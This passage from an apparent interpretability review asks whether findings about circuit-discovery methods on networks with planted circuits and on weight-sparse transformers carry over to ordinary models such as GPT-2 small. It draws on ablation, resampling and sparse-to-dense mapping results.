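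### From built networks to ordinary ones

The lessons about methods carry over best to other networks. Zero ablation can rank the planted circuit below much worse ones, and a search can return 30 faithful circuits from a network with one planted mechanism. Getting either result on GPT-2 small would therefore not show that it lacks a mechanism. Gupta and colleagues argue that a program that fails on their small networks will not succeed on large language models. That is reasonable unless the failure comes from something peculiar to the benchmark, which may be the case for EAP.

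The uniqueness of a planted mechanism carries over much less well to ordinary networks, because the builders trained for it and ordinary training does not require it. In the network Gupta and colleagues planted with an IOI circuit, resampling a single component of the circuit changed the answer between 48% and 100% of the time, and resampling any other component changed it at most 0.1% of the time. In GPT-2 small, leaving aside the first MLP, the averages were 2.8% for components in the published IOI circuit and 0.9% for the rest, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. GPT-2 small evidently spreads the task over many components, or has backups for them, and the boundary of its circuit is much less sharp than that of the planted one.

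Weight-sparse transformers are closer to ordinary models because nobody chose their mechanisms. The long lists that caused errors in the sparse model also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that both kinds of model count brackets in a similar way. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. However, they had trained the sparse model to match the dense model's activations, so the experiment shows that the two represent the same information, but does not show that the dense model processes it through the same small circuit.
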